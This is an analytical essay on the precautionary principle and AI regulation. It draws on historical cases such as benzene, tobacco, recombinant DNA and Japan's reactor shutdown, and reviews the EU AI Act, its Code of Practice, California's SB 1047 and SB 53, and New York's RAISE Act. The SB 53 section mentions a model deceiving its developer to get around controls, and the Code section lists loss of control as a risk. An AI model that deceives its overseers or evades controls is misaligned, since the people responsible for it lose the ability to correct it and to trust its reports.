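How a regulator should respond to an expert's estimate depends on whether more research could change it. If it could not, the regulator might as well compare the costs and decide. If research could change the estimate, it makes more sense to choose a measure that is easy to reverse and to pay for the research, provided it can produce an answer in time.

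Lohn also shows that the groups that estimated 0.1 and 25 per cent could, in theory, see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. Sceptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned experts at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] have the same Belief and would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked them the questions that would show by how much.

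The method has serious limits, and Lohn admits several. Experts still have to invent the numbers, and they have had less practice with Belief than with probability. The results depend heavily on how an analyst reads and combines the answers. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 per cent, because each adds some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2 per cent and another gives 3. Most AI experts have read the same papers, so their opinions are not independent. Lohn recommends a different method for that case, which is closer to taking an average.

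Another weakness of the probability formula is that it ignores the unknown part. An expert with very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], gets a probability of 100 per cent. Dividing the unknown part equally between the two outcomes would instead give about 50 per cent, and would raise the second expert's probability above from 25 per cent to about 50. When the unknown part is this large, the probability depends mostly on the convention used to handle it.

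High Plausibility is also a poor guide to action, although Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. An event can have high Plausibility just because nobody has studied it, so a regulator who acted on Plausibility alone would have to take precautions against every danger that people know nothing about. Gardiner's rule has the same problem, so he added the condition that a threat be realistic.

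Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. If an expert answers "very weak" to both, the regulator learns that the estimate rests on little evidence, which "25 per cent" alone would not show.

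## What past technologies show about regulating too early and too late

Historians and epidemiologists can check what happened when earlier governments acted on weak evidence or refused to, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe. The European Environment Agency concluded from the fourteen hazards it studied that regulators must weigh the harm of restricting innovation too much against the harm of permitting too much, and that regulators had ignored even "loud and late" warnings. But the agency had picked hazards on which governments were slow to act, a pattern that benzene and tobacco fit. Japan's nuclear shutdown and the early rules on genetic engineering are better guides to the harm precaution can do.

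### Benzene and the missing estimate

Benzene is a liquid used in fuels, solvents and rubber. Infante's *Benzene* traces the warnings to 1897, when a Swedish doctor found a severe bone marrow disease in young women who made bicycle tyres. By the mid-1970s, US government researchers had concluded from studies of heavily exposed workers that benzene also caused leukaemia, but hardly anyone had data on low exposures. The legal limit in American workplaces was then 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over an eight-hour day.

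In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It had only one study with any evidence of leukaemia among workers exposed at or below the old limit. Three of 594 workers at Dow Chemical had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths would be expected, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more such deaths in only about one in 900 similar groups. But the three had probably also worked with other dangerous chemicals, and none of Dow's more heavily exposed workers had died of leukaemia.

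OSHA applied the strong form of the precautionary principle. Its policy was to assume that any dose of a carcinogen was dangerous unless industry proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that companies could achieve. It did not try to calculate the risk at 10 ppm. The agency expected the new limit to reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers and to cost companies $266 million for equipment, about $200 million in running costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years, a figure OSHA rejected without offering its own.

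The Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four in July 1980. In the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) read the law as covering only "significant" risks and held that OSHA had to show that long exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes.

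Stevens wrote that OSHA need not wait for deaths, calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty, though the ruling is sometimes remembered as requiring deaths first. The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and a modelled estimate would have been enough. He also suggested that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below whatever limit it set, then tighten the limit if the results were bad. This is close to what Casper and colleagues want for AI, which is rules that produce evidence.

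Seven years later, *Benzene and leukemia* (Rinsky, Smith and colleagues, 1987) provided the estimate. It found that rubber workers died of leukaemia at 3.4 times the normal rate, though with only nine deaths, the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 6.4 times. The researchers also worked out how much benzene each worker had breathed, using old air samples and interpolating where there were none. This let them relate the risk to the dose, which they could not have done from the number of deaths alone.

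OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) then restored the 1 ppm limit, effective that December. According to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), OSHA predicted ten extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime even at the new limit. That is ten times the risk Stevens had given as an example of one worth acting on. OSHA went no lower because it thought industry could not meet a lower limit. The limit was still 1 ppm in 2023, according to Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier industry remains in denial* (2023).

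Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay...*, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987, while regulation was delayed, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia, plus some from other blood diseases. The estimate combined exposure figures for 238,000 workers with the relation between dose and leukaemia in three studies, and assumed that a smaller or shorter exposure causes proportionately fewer deaths.

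Whether the delay was justified depends on which end of that range is right. Under OSHA's forecast, nine years of compliance would have cost about $730 million, or $1.5 million per leukaemia death prevented if the delay killed 490 people and $24 million if it killed 30. American agencies now value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million, which is a little under $3 million in 1978 prices. By that standard, the delay was not worth the savings if it killed 490 people, but it was defensible if it killed 30. Counting the other diseases makes the delay look worse. The case for it is also weaker because it saved companies less than $730 million, since they eventually had to buy much of the equipment anyway.

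### Tobacco and the demand for more proof

The evidence against cigarettes was the best kind available without an experiment on people. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, compared lung cancer patients with other patients and found that many more of the lung cancer patients were heavy smokers. Such studies rely on people's memories, so in 1951 Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and then tracked deaths among the roughly 40,000 who replied. By 1956, the heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at more than twenty times the rate of the non-smokers.

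In January 1954, American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Some of the doubts were reasonable at first. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the industry, suggested that the same genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Researchers could test this idea, and it fitted poorly with the finding that people who quit smoking reduced their risk. But the companies kept asking for more research after scientists had answered the main objections. A 1969 internal memo at one of them, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product".

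The US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men in 1964. Printed warnings, a very mild measure, appeared on packets in 1966, sixteen years after the first large studies. Cigarette advertisements stopped airing on American television and radio in 1971.

*Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States* (Holford, Meza and colleagues, 2014) estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans early between 1964 and 2012, and that efforts to reduce smoking prevented another 8 million early deaths. These figures do not show how many people an official warning in 1954 would have saved, and many smokers would have ignored it. But if it had prevented only a thousandth as many early deaths as the later efforts did, it would have prevented 8,000, sixteen times the highest estimate for the benzene delay.

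People who want observed harm before costly rules would have accepted tobacco regulation in the late 1950s. The tobacco case is therefore stronger evidence that their standard needs a clear definition than that the standard is wrong.

### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some planned to put genes from animal tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Others pointed out that a modified strain might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had seen this happen or had a model of how likely it was. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they acknowledged that the risks were potential and had not been demonstrated. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until after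 a meeting to discuss them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and to match the precautions to the suspected danger. Experiments that seemed harmless would need only ordinary laboratory practice, while more worrying ones would need sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could not live outside them. A few experiments would be postponed. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into binding conditions for its grants.

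Researchers then tested whether the experiments were as dangerous as feared. A team at NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus alone. Other work showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

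The pause lasted about seven months. Some work on tumour viruses waited several years, and nobody has estimated the total harm from that delay. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the letter and later thought it had been a mistake. But the rules hardly slowed the first medical product. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, while the strict rules were in force, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

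In the earlier comparison of permanent and temporary decisions, a one-period delay was attractive only if evidence arrived during it. Evidence did arrive in this case, because biologists could try to produce the feared event in mice. The restrictions also held up the work of the scientists who had proposed them, so those scientists had strong reason to do the tests and press for a review.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

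In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three of its reactors melted down. Nuclear power had supplied nearly 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. Over the next fourteen months Japan's other reactors stopped one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. Apart from two that ran for about a year, none ran again until August 2015. The accident had shown that the danger was real, but nobody knew how likely another one was at a different site.

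Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident affected people's health. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others. The accident had changed prices for reasons unrelated to how ill or poor people in each region were, so the regional differences worked almost like an experiment. Households used less electricity as it became more expensive, and cold weather killed more people where prices had risen most, because people heated their homes less.

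*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, estimated that Japan's decision to stop nuclear production caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold about 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be near 4,600 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. Evacuating the area around Fukushima had killed about 1,230 people, many of them old or ill, and the paper's abstract concluded that stopping nuclear production had killed more people than the accident.

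The abstract of the published version leaves that comparison out, and it is the wrong one for judging the decision, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The better comparison is between the 4,600 deaths and those the reactors would have caused between 2011 and 2014 if they had kept running. For the expected deaths to reach 4,600, Japan would have needed nearly four more accidents as deadly as Fukushima, or a 5 per cent chance of one that killed 92,000 people. Neither seems likely, though a government could reasonably count contaminated land and abandoned towns as well as deaths.

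The study's estimate is also less certain than a direct count, because it assumes that price, rather than the general upheaval after the disaster, explains the difference between regions. Even a justified precaution can need further measures to limit the harm it causes. Help with winter heating bills, for example, might have spared some of the victims without restarting any reactors.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

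Critics of precaution have published many lists of needless scares. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume of *Late lessons*, it invited industry to submit examples of precautionary action that had proved unnecessary, but received none it considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

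For Hansen and Tickner, a case had to pass two tests. First, a public authority must have suspected a risk and imposed a measure to reduce it, which excludes mere media scares and products that companies withdrew voluntarily. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then national ones, then journal articles. Their verdicts add up as follows.

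| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, electric blankets, genetically modified organisms |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| No authority ever restricted it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
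| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, southern corn leaf blight |

The inclusion of 28 real risks reflects badly on the people who compiled the lists. Anyone who cites the lists as proof that regulators overreact is counting acid rain and the ozone hole as examples of overreaction.

Only two of the four confirmed false alarms led regulators to restrict a product. The United States required a warning on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that scientists later found does not apply to humans. American regulators also stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food because of animal studies whose findings later research did not confirm. In the other two cases, officials acted vigorously against a natural threat that did far less harm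 than they expected. In one of these, the US government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 to make up for expected losses from a disease that had devastated the crop the year before. The disease returned, but its effect was not devastating.

In January 1976 a new influenza strain infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors linked it to a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December. The government stopped the programme, and the expected epidemic never came.

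The decision to spend $135 million on vaccination was probably reasonable at the time. The influenza epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, the spending made sense at any probability of an epidemic above about 2 to 3.5 per cent, and most of the experts thought the probability was much higher. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was wrong given what was known then, and they criticise the process more than the choice. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its members feared that distribution would take too long.

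The review concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Its evidence supports a narrower claim, that critics have been careless with their examples. The 88 cases come from books and articles by people arguing a point, not from a sample of all regulations, so four in 88 doesn't measure how often regulators act on false alarms. The missed dangers in the agency's first volume aren't a representative sample either, because the agency chose them for having been missed.

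The criteria also make a false alarm hard to confirm. According to the chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had at that time listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless product can therefore stay in the unsettled group for decades. If a third of the 32 unsettled cases were harmless products that authorities had restricted, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about fifteen.

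A bigger difficulty is that the review's criteria for a false alarm depend on whether the danger was real, and a rule against a real danger can still do more harm than good. Reactors do sometimes melt down, so Japan's shutdown could never count as a false alarm, even if it killed several thousand people and saved nobody. Hansen and Tickner also don't count the older American halt in reactor building as a false alarm, partly because economics had as much to do with it as fear. They discuss the objection that the halt made the country more dependent on fossil fuels, but do not estimate how many people the extra smoke killed.

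### Are false alarms harder to see?

A missed danger usually leaves sick people and sometimes leads to lawsuits. When a false alarm prevents a treatment from being developed, neither the patients who die without it nor their doctors know it was possible, and no critic could have put it on a list of 88 alleged false alarms. The true number of false alarms is therefore probably higher than any survey of published complaints will show, though nobody can say by how much.

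Regulating too late, like regulating too early, can cause deaths that nobody can trace to particular people. Nobody can identify the workers who died because of the benzene delay, since leukaemia from benzene looks like any other leukaemia. Researchers had to infer the number from exposure records, much as Neidell and colleagues inferred the deaths from Japan's reactor shutdown from prices and death records. Forgone benefits are harder to estimate when a product never existed, because there are no records of its use. Japan's reactors had been running, so people could see what changed when they stopped.

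*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps were presumably worthless or intrusive, and the law was meant to remove intrusive ones. But the study shows that economists can measure lost innovation when they have a long record from before the rule.

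False alarms can also have useful by-products. Hansen and Tickner point out that doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and that the swine flu programme left the country with a nationwide system for tracking disease. This is fair, but the government could have paid for disease tracking without vaccinating 40 million people. A better argument is that a false alarm may do little damage when there are good alternatives. The long hesitation over food irradiation did little damage because clean factories and kitchens could achieve much the same result.

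### Claimed and measured costs of AI rules

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes the most systematic case that precaution holds back AI. It argues that precautionary rules make AI slower and more expensive to develop, lower its quality and discourage people from using it. It predicts that this will lead to higher prices, slower growth, fewer social benefits and a weaker position against foreign rivals. This is plausible, because a company that must document, test and wait has less money and time for everything else. But the report relies on examples and reasoning, and does not measure the total effect.

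In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation forecast that the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. It estimated that a small company using one high-risk system might have to pay up to €400,000, or 40 per cent of the profit of a firm earning €1 million a year. Researchers who had worked on the cost study behind these figures objected that its highest costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that had none of the required procedures in place.

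*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for more than two dozen environmental and safety rules. The predictions were too high about half the time and too low much less often, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. The same might happen with AI, since much of compliance is paperwork and testing that AI itself can increasingly do.

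Measured costs are much scarcer. The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems that accounted for most of the 2021 estimate, so nobody has yet paid the full cost of complying with them. In November 2025, the European Commission predicted that its proposal to simplify EU digital laws would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this is also a forecast, and it covers rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI.

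Delays are easier to observe than the harm they cause. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the European Union only in March 2025, and blamed Europe's complicated rules for the eighteen-month gap. It is hard to estimate how much Europeans lost, because they could use competing assistants in the meantime. The main obstacle was also data protection law, which predates the AI Act and has little to do with catastrophic risk. Critics who cite such delays as evidence against AI safety rules are therefore mostly describing the effects of privacy law.

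For now, the case against precaution in AI rests on predictions, as does much of the case for it. A forecast that a law will cost €31 billion is at best a modelled estimate, and the claim that it will deprive Europe of a generation of innovation is conjecture. People who want to hold forecasts of harm to a high standard should hold forecasts of lost growth to the same standard.

### What carries over to AI

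The benzene estimate depended on records kept for another purpose. Without air samples from the 1940s onwards, nine deaths in a rubber factory would have shown that benzene was dangerous, but not at what dose. Similarly, if AI companies do not log how their systems behave and what goes wrong, later researchers will not be able to work out which uses were risky, however many incidents there have been. This is probably the most transferable lesson, and acting on it takes few resources.

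The lesson from tobacco partly applies to AI. Like the cigarette companies, AI companies hold much of the evidence about their products and pay for much of the research. But the harm from tobacco took decades to appear. For harms that show up within days, such as cyberattacks, AI regulators may get evidence from repeated cases much sooner than Doll and Hill could.

Waiting for evidence works less well when a technology changes quickly. Benzene was the same molecule in 1987 as in 1897, so all ninety years of evidence remained relevant. The OECD reports a warning from the European Environment Agency that fast-changing products have often been modified by the time their harm is clear, which lets their makers claim again that they are safe. The agency recommends acting on weaker evidence than scientists normally require to accept that something causes harm. That would mean more false alarms,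 so it makes most sense for low-cost measures such as warning labels or monitoring requirements.

AI researchers often cite Asilomar as a model. Its graded precautions and the practice of relaxing them would transfer well enough to AI, but the circumstances are different. In 1975 a single agency paid for much of the work and could enforce the rules by withholding grants, and hardly any companies were involved. Today's AI developers are competing companies in several countries, with enormous sums already invested. The biologists could also test directly whether their fear was justified. AI researchers can do this for some dangers, but they have no equivalent of the mouse experiments for a loss of control.

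Japan's experience shows that withdrawing something people already depend on can do harm. Switching off an AI system that hospitals or power companies rely on could do similar damage, and much of it might fall on people who had never heard of the risk.

None of the four cases involved a disaster that left no chance to learn from it. Governments could count the deaths from benzene and smoking and then change the rules. Only the biologists of 1974 feared something that might spread and be impossible to contain, and their fear proved unfounded. This is mildly reassuring about expert alarm, but by the rule of three, one case without a disaster is almost no evidence about the next.

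## What current AI rules require before harm has been shown

Most AI rules now in force apply before anyone has shown harm. Whether they apply depends on facts officials can check in advance, such as what a system is for, how much computing power went into its training, or how much its developer earns. Most of the duties they impose are procedural. Outright bans are rarer and mainly cover uses that legislators consider wrong in themselves.

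### The EU's risk classes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, including social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour and treating them worse because of it) and software that infers employees' emotions at work. A larger class of "high-risk" uses includes ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Companies that sell systems for these uses must assess the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human supervision possible. For chatbots, a company's main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and for spam filters it has almost no duties.

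The duties depend on how an AI system is used, so a company with no record of harm has the same duties as a careless one. Evidence matters earlier, when officials decide which uses to classify as high-risk. The European Commission may add a use to that class after considering, among other things, whether it has already harmed people or raised significant concern, and whether people can easily reverse the outcome. Documented complaints can count, so the evidence can fall well short of a statistical record.

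Vargas and De Gregorio argue in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* that EU digital law now rests more on fundamental rights and democratic values than on scientific risk assessment. A regulator can compare micrograms of a pollutant with a legal limit, but no such unit exists for lost privacy or an unfair decision. Public agencies decide whether a drug may go on sale, but under digital law companies mostly assess their own systems. The authorities usually step in only after harm or a breach of the rules, and Vargas and De Gregorio warn that people's rights may suffer in the meantime.

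This describes the banned uses well. A country can ban torture without estimating how many people it would injure, and it can ban social scoring the same way. The dispute between people who demand evidence of harm and people who demand precaution is about risk, so it has little bearing on such bans. But Vargas and De Gregorio overstate how hard these harms are to measure. A researcher can send a hiring program thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the rejections, which provides evidence from repeated cases that a right was violated.

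They also write that EU digital policy does not formally invoke the precautionary principle, although they see elements of it in the AI Act's bans and in its technical threshold for the most powerful models. A document written to help companies comply with the Act's rules for those models does name the principle.

### A threshold in computing power

General-purpose models have no single use to classify, so the Act uses a different trigger. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion calculations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. Developers know their model's total before anyone has tested the model or been harmed by it. They can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

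Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CSET (2025), the Washington research centre where Lohn works, points out that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. In July 2025 the Commission therefore published a Code of Practice, drafted under the leadership of independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support, while Meta refused to sign.

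The experts who led the drafting of the Code's longest chapter, reprinted online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. The experts wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well. Otherwise, they warned, the chapter would increasingly apply to models no longer near the frontier.

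### How the Code applies the precautionary principle

Companies that sign the Code "recognise the important role of the Precautionary Principle" in recital (g), particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. They also recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For example, if a model has 2 million users and the number doubles every six months, its developer should consider what could go wrong when it has 8 million users a year later.

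The Commission's guide of 2000 treated extrapolation as ordinary risk assessment and reserved precaution for cases where scientists had too little information to extrapolate. The Code instead uses the precautionary principle as the reason for extrapolating. This version of the principle is milder, because projecting a measured trend takes less conjecture than acting on a suspicion, but it is also less useful for a danger that does not follow from any trend.

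The Code's detailed measures impose duties, which a recital does not do by itself. Suppose a company is about to release a model that finds flaws in software. It first writes scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. Then it tests the model, studies past incidents, perhaps interviews experts, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined, each with a description of the safeguards it would need. The first tier might be the ability to find known flaws, the second the ability to break into a small firm's network without human help, and the third the ability to disable a power station. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached, so the company has to plan for abilities that no one has yet observed in the model. This resembles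 an if-then rule, except that the company chooses the trigger.

The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. For example, it might give a 20 per cent chance within six months and a 70 per cent chance within eighteen. It may use surveys and pooled forecasts, but it must state its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this part of the Code, because it calls for forecasts of AI's abilities, which people can check against the next few models.

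Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess four risks, whatever the evidence for them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For loss of control, the estimate of harm can be little more than conjecture. The Code lets companies give their estimates in words such as "moderate", which avoids false precision but will make the estimates hard for outsiders to compare.

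A company that has signed the Code may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that people get around. The margin works like a toxicologist's safety factor, but the Code does not set its size. If the company can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it has to act before going ahead, so a forecast alone can delay a release.

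The main weakness is that each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in making companies define the tiers beforehand, because they cannot then quietly relax them just before a release. Companies can still revise their frameworks, but they have to explain the change in a log and show the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public will see much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

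The AI Office has to judge whether a company's criteria are reasonable, so it needs people who understand the models. In July 2025 the leading drafters called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also wanted the Code reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years, which would make it provisional, as precautionary measures should be under the Commission's own guide.

If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the Code requires the company to reassess its framework without waiting for the annual review. Reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which slightly weakens the incentive to hide accidents. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, like those behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026, is at best a borderline case.

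### The duties that the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association. The delay covers most of the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had proposed it largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

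The systemic-risk duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them. The EU has delayed rules against harms that people can already count, such as biased rejections by hiring software, while keeping rules against harms that are partly conjectural. This is probably less because of any view about how much evidence a rule needs than because the high-risk rules apply to thousands of ordinary businesses and the systemic-risk rules to a few very large companies.

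The same amendment added two bans. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. Both bans address harm that has already been observed, so even the strictest sceptics of precaution could support them.

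Less than four months after the postponement, the Commission's scientific advisers and ethics advisers published a joint statement. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers write in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice", and they warn against compromising existing law. They would let lower-risk applications develop faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate models without depending on the companies that make them.

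Reversibility is a sensible addition to the Act's classes, for the reasons economists give. A chatbot that gives bad recipes and an AI agent that can transfer a bank's reserves might run on the same model, but only the agent can do irreversible damage. However, the Commission does not have to follow the statement's advice.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly enacted a substantive rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical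 infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill covering only the largest models. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that such a law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

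He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that lawmakers consider modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as observed harms. Bommasani, who had earlier called for a high evidentiary standard, was one of its lead writers. The report supplied part of the definition missing from the 2024 statement and accepted evidence from well below the top of the scale.

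In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations that he had criticised, but with much milder consequences. Covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not allow the state to stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

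Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident the law defines require that somebody has died or been injured or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a high threshold for a law meant to produce evidence, because an attack by AI agents that steals data but injures nobody might not count.

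New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a clause forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this clause and brought the law close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office to oversee them.

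| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned uses | Purpose of the system | Do not sell or use it | Yes |
| EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Purpose of the system | Assess risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Until the company complies |
| EU, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 calculations in training | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Under the Code, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
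| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 calculations, costing over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown, outside audits | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a framework and reports, disclose incidents | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | No |

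In both states, politicians who disagreed about whether to create a power to block releases could agree on transparency. But neither law specifies any finding that would lead to stricter duties.

### Federal law

As of December 2026, federal law has no general equivalent of these state laws. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law without action by Congress or a court. Mandatory federal testing, which Microsoft supports, is still a proposal.

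### California's suit against OpenAI

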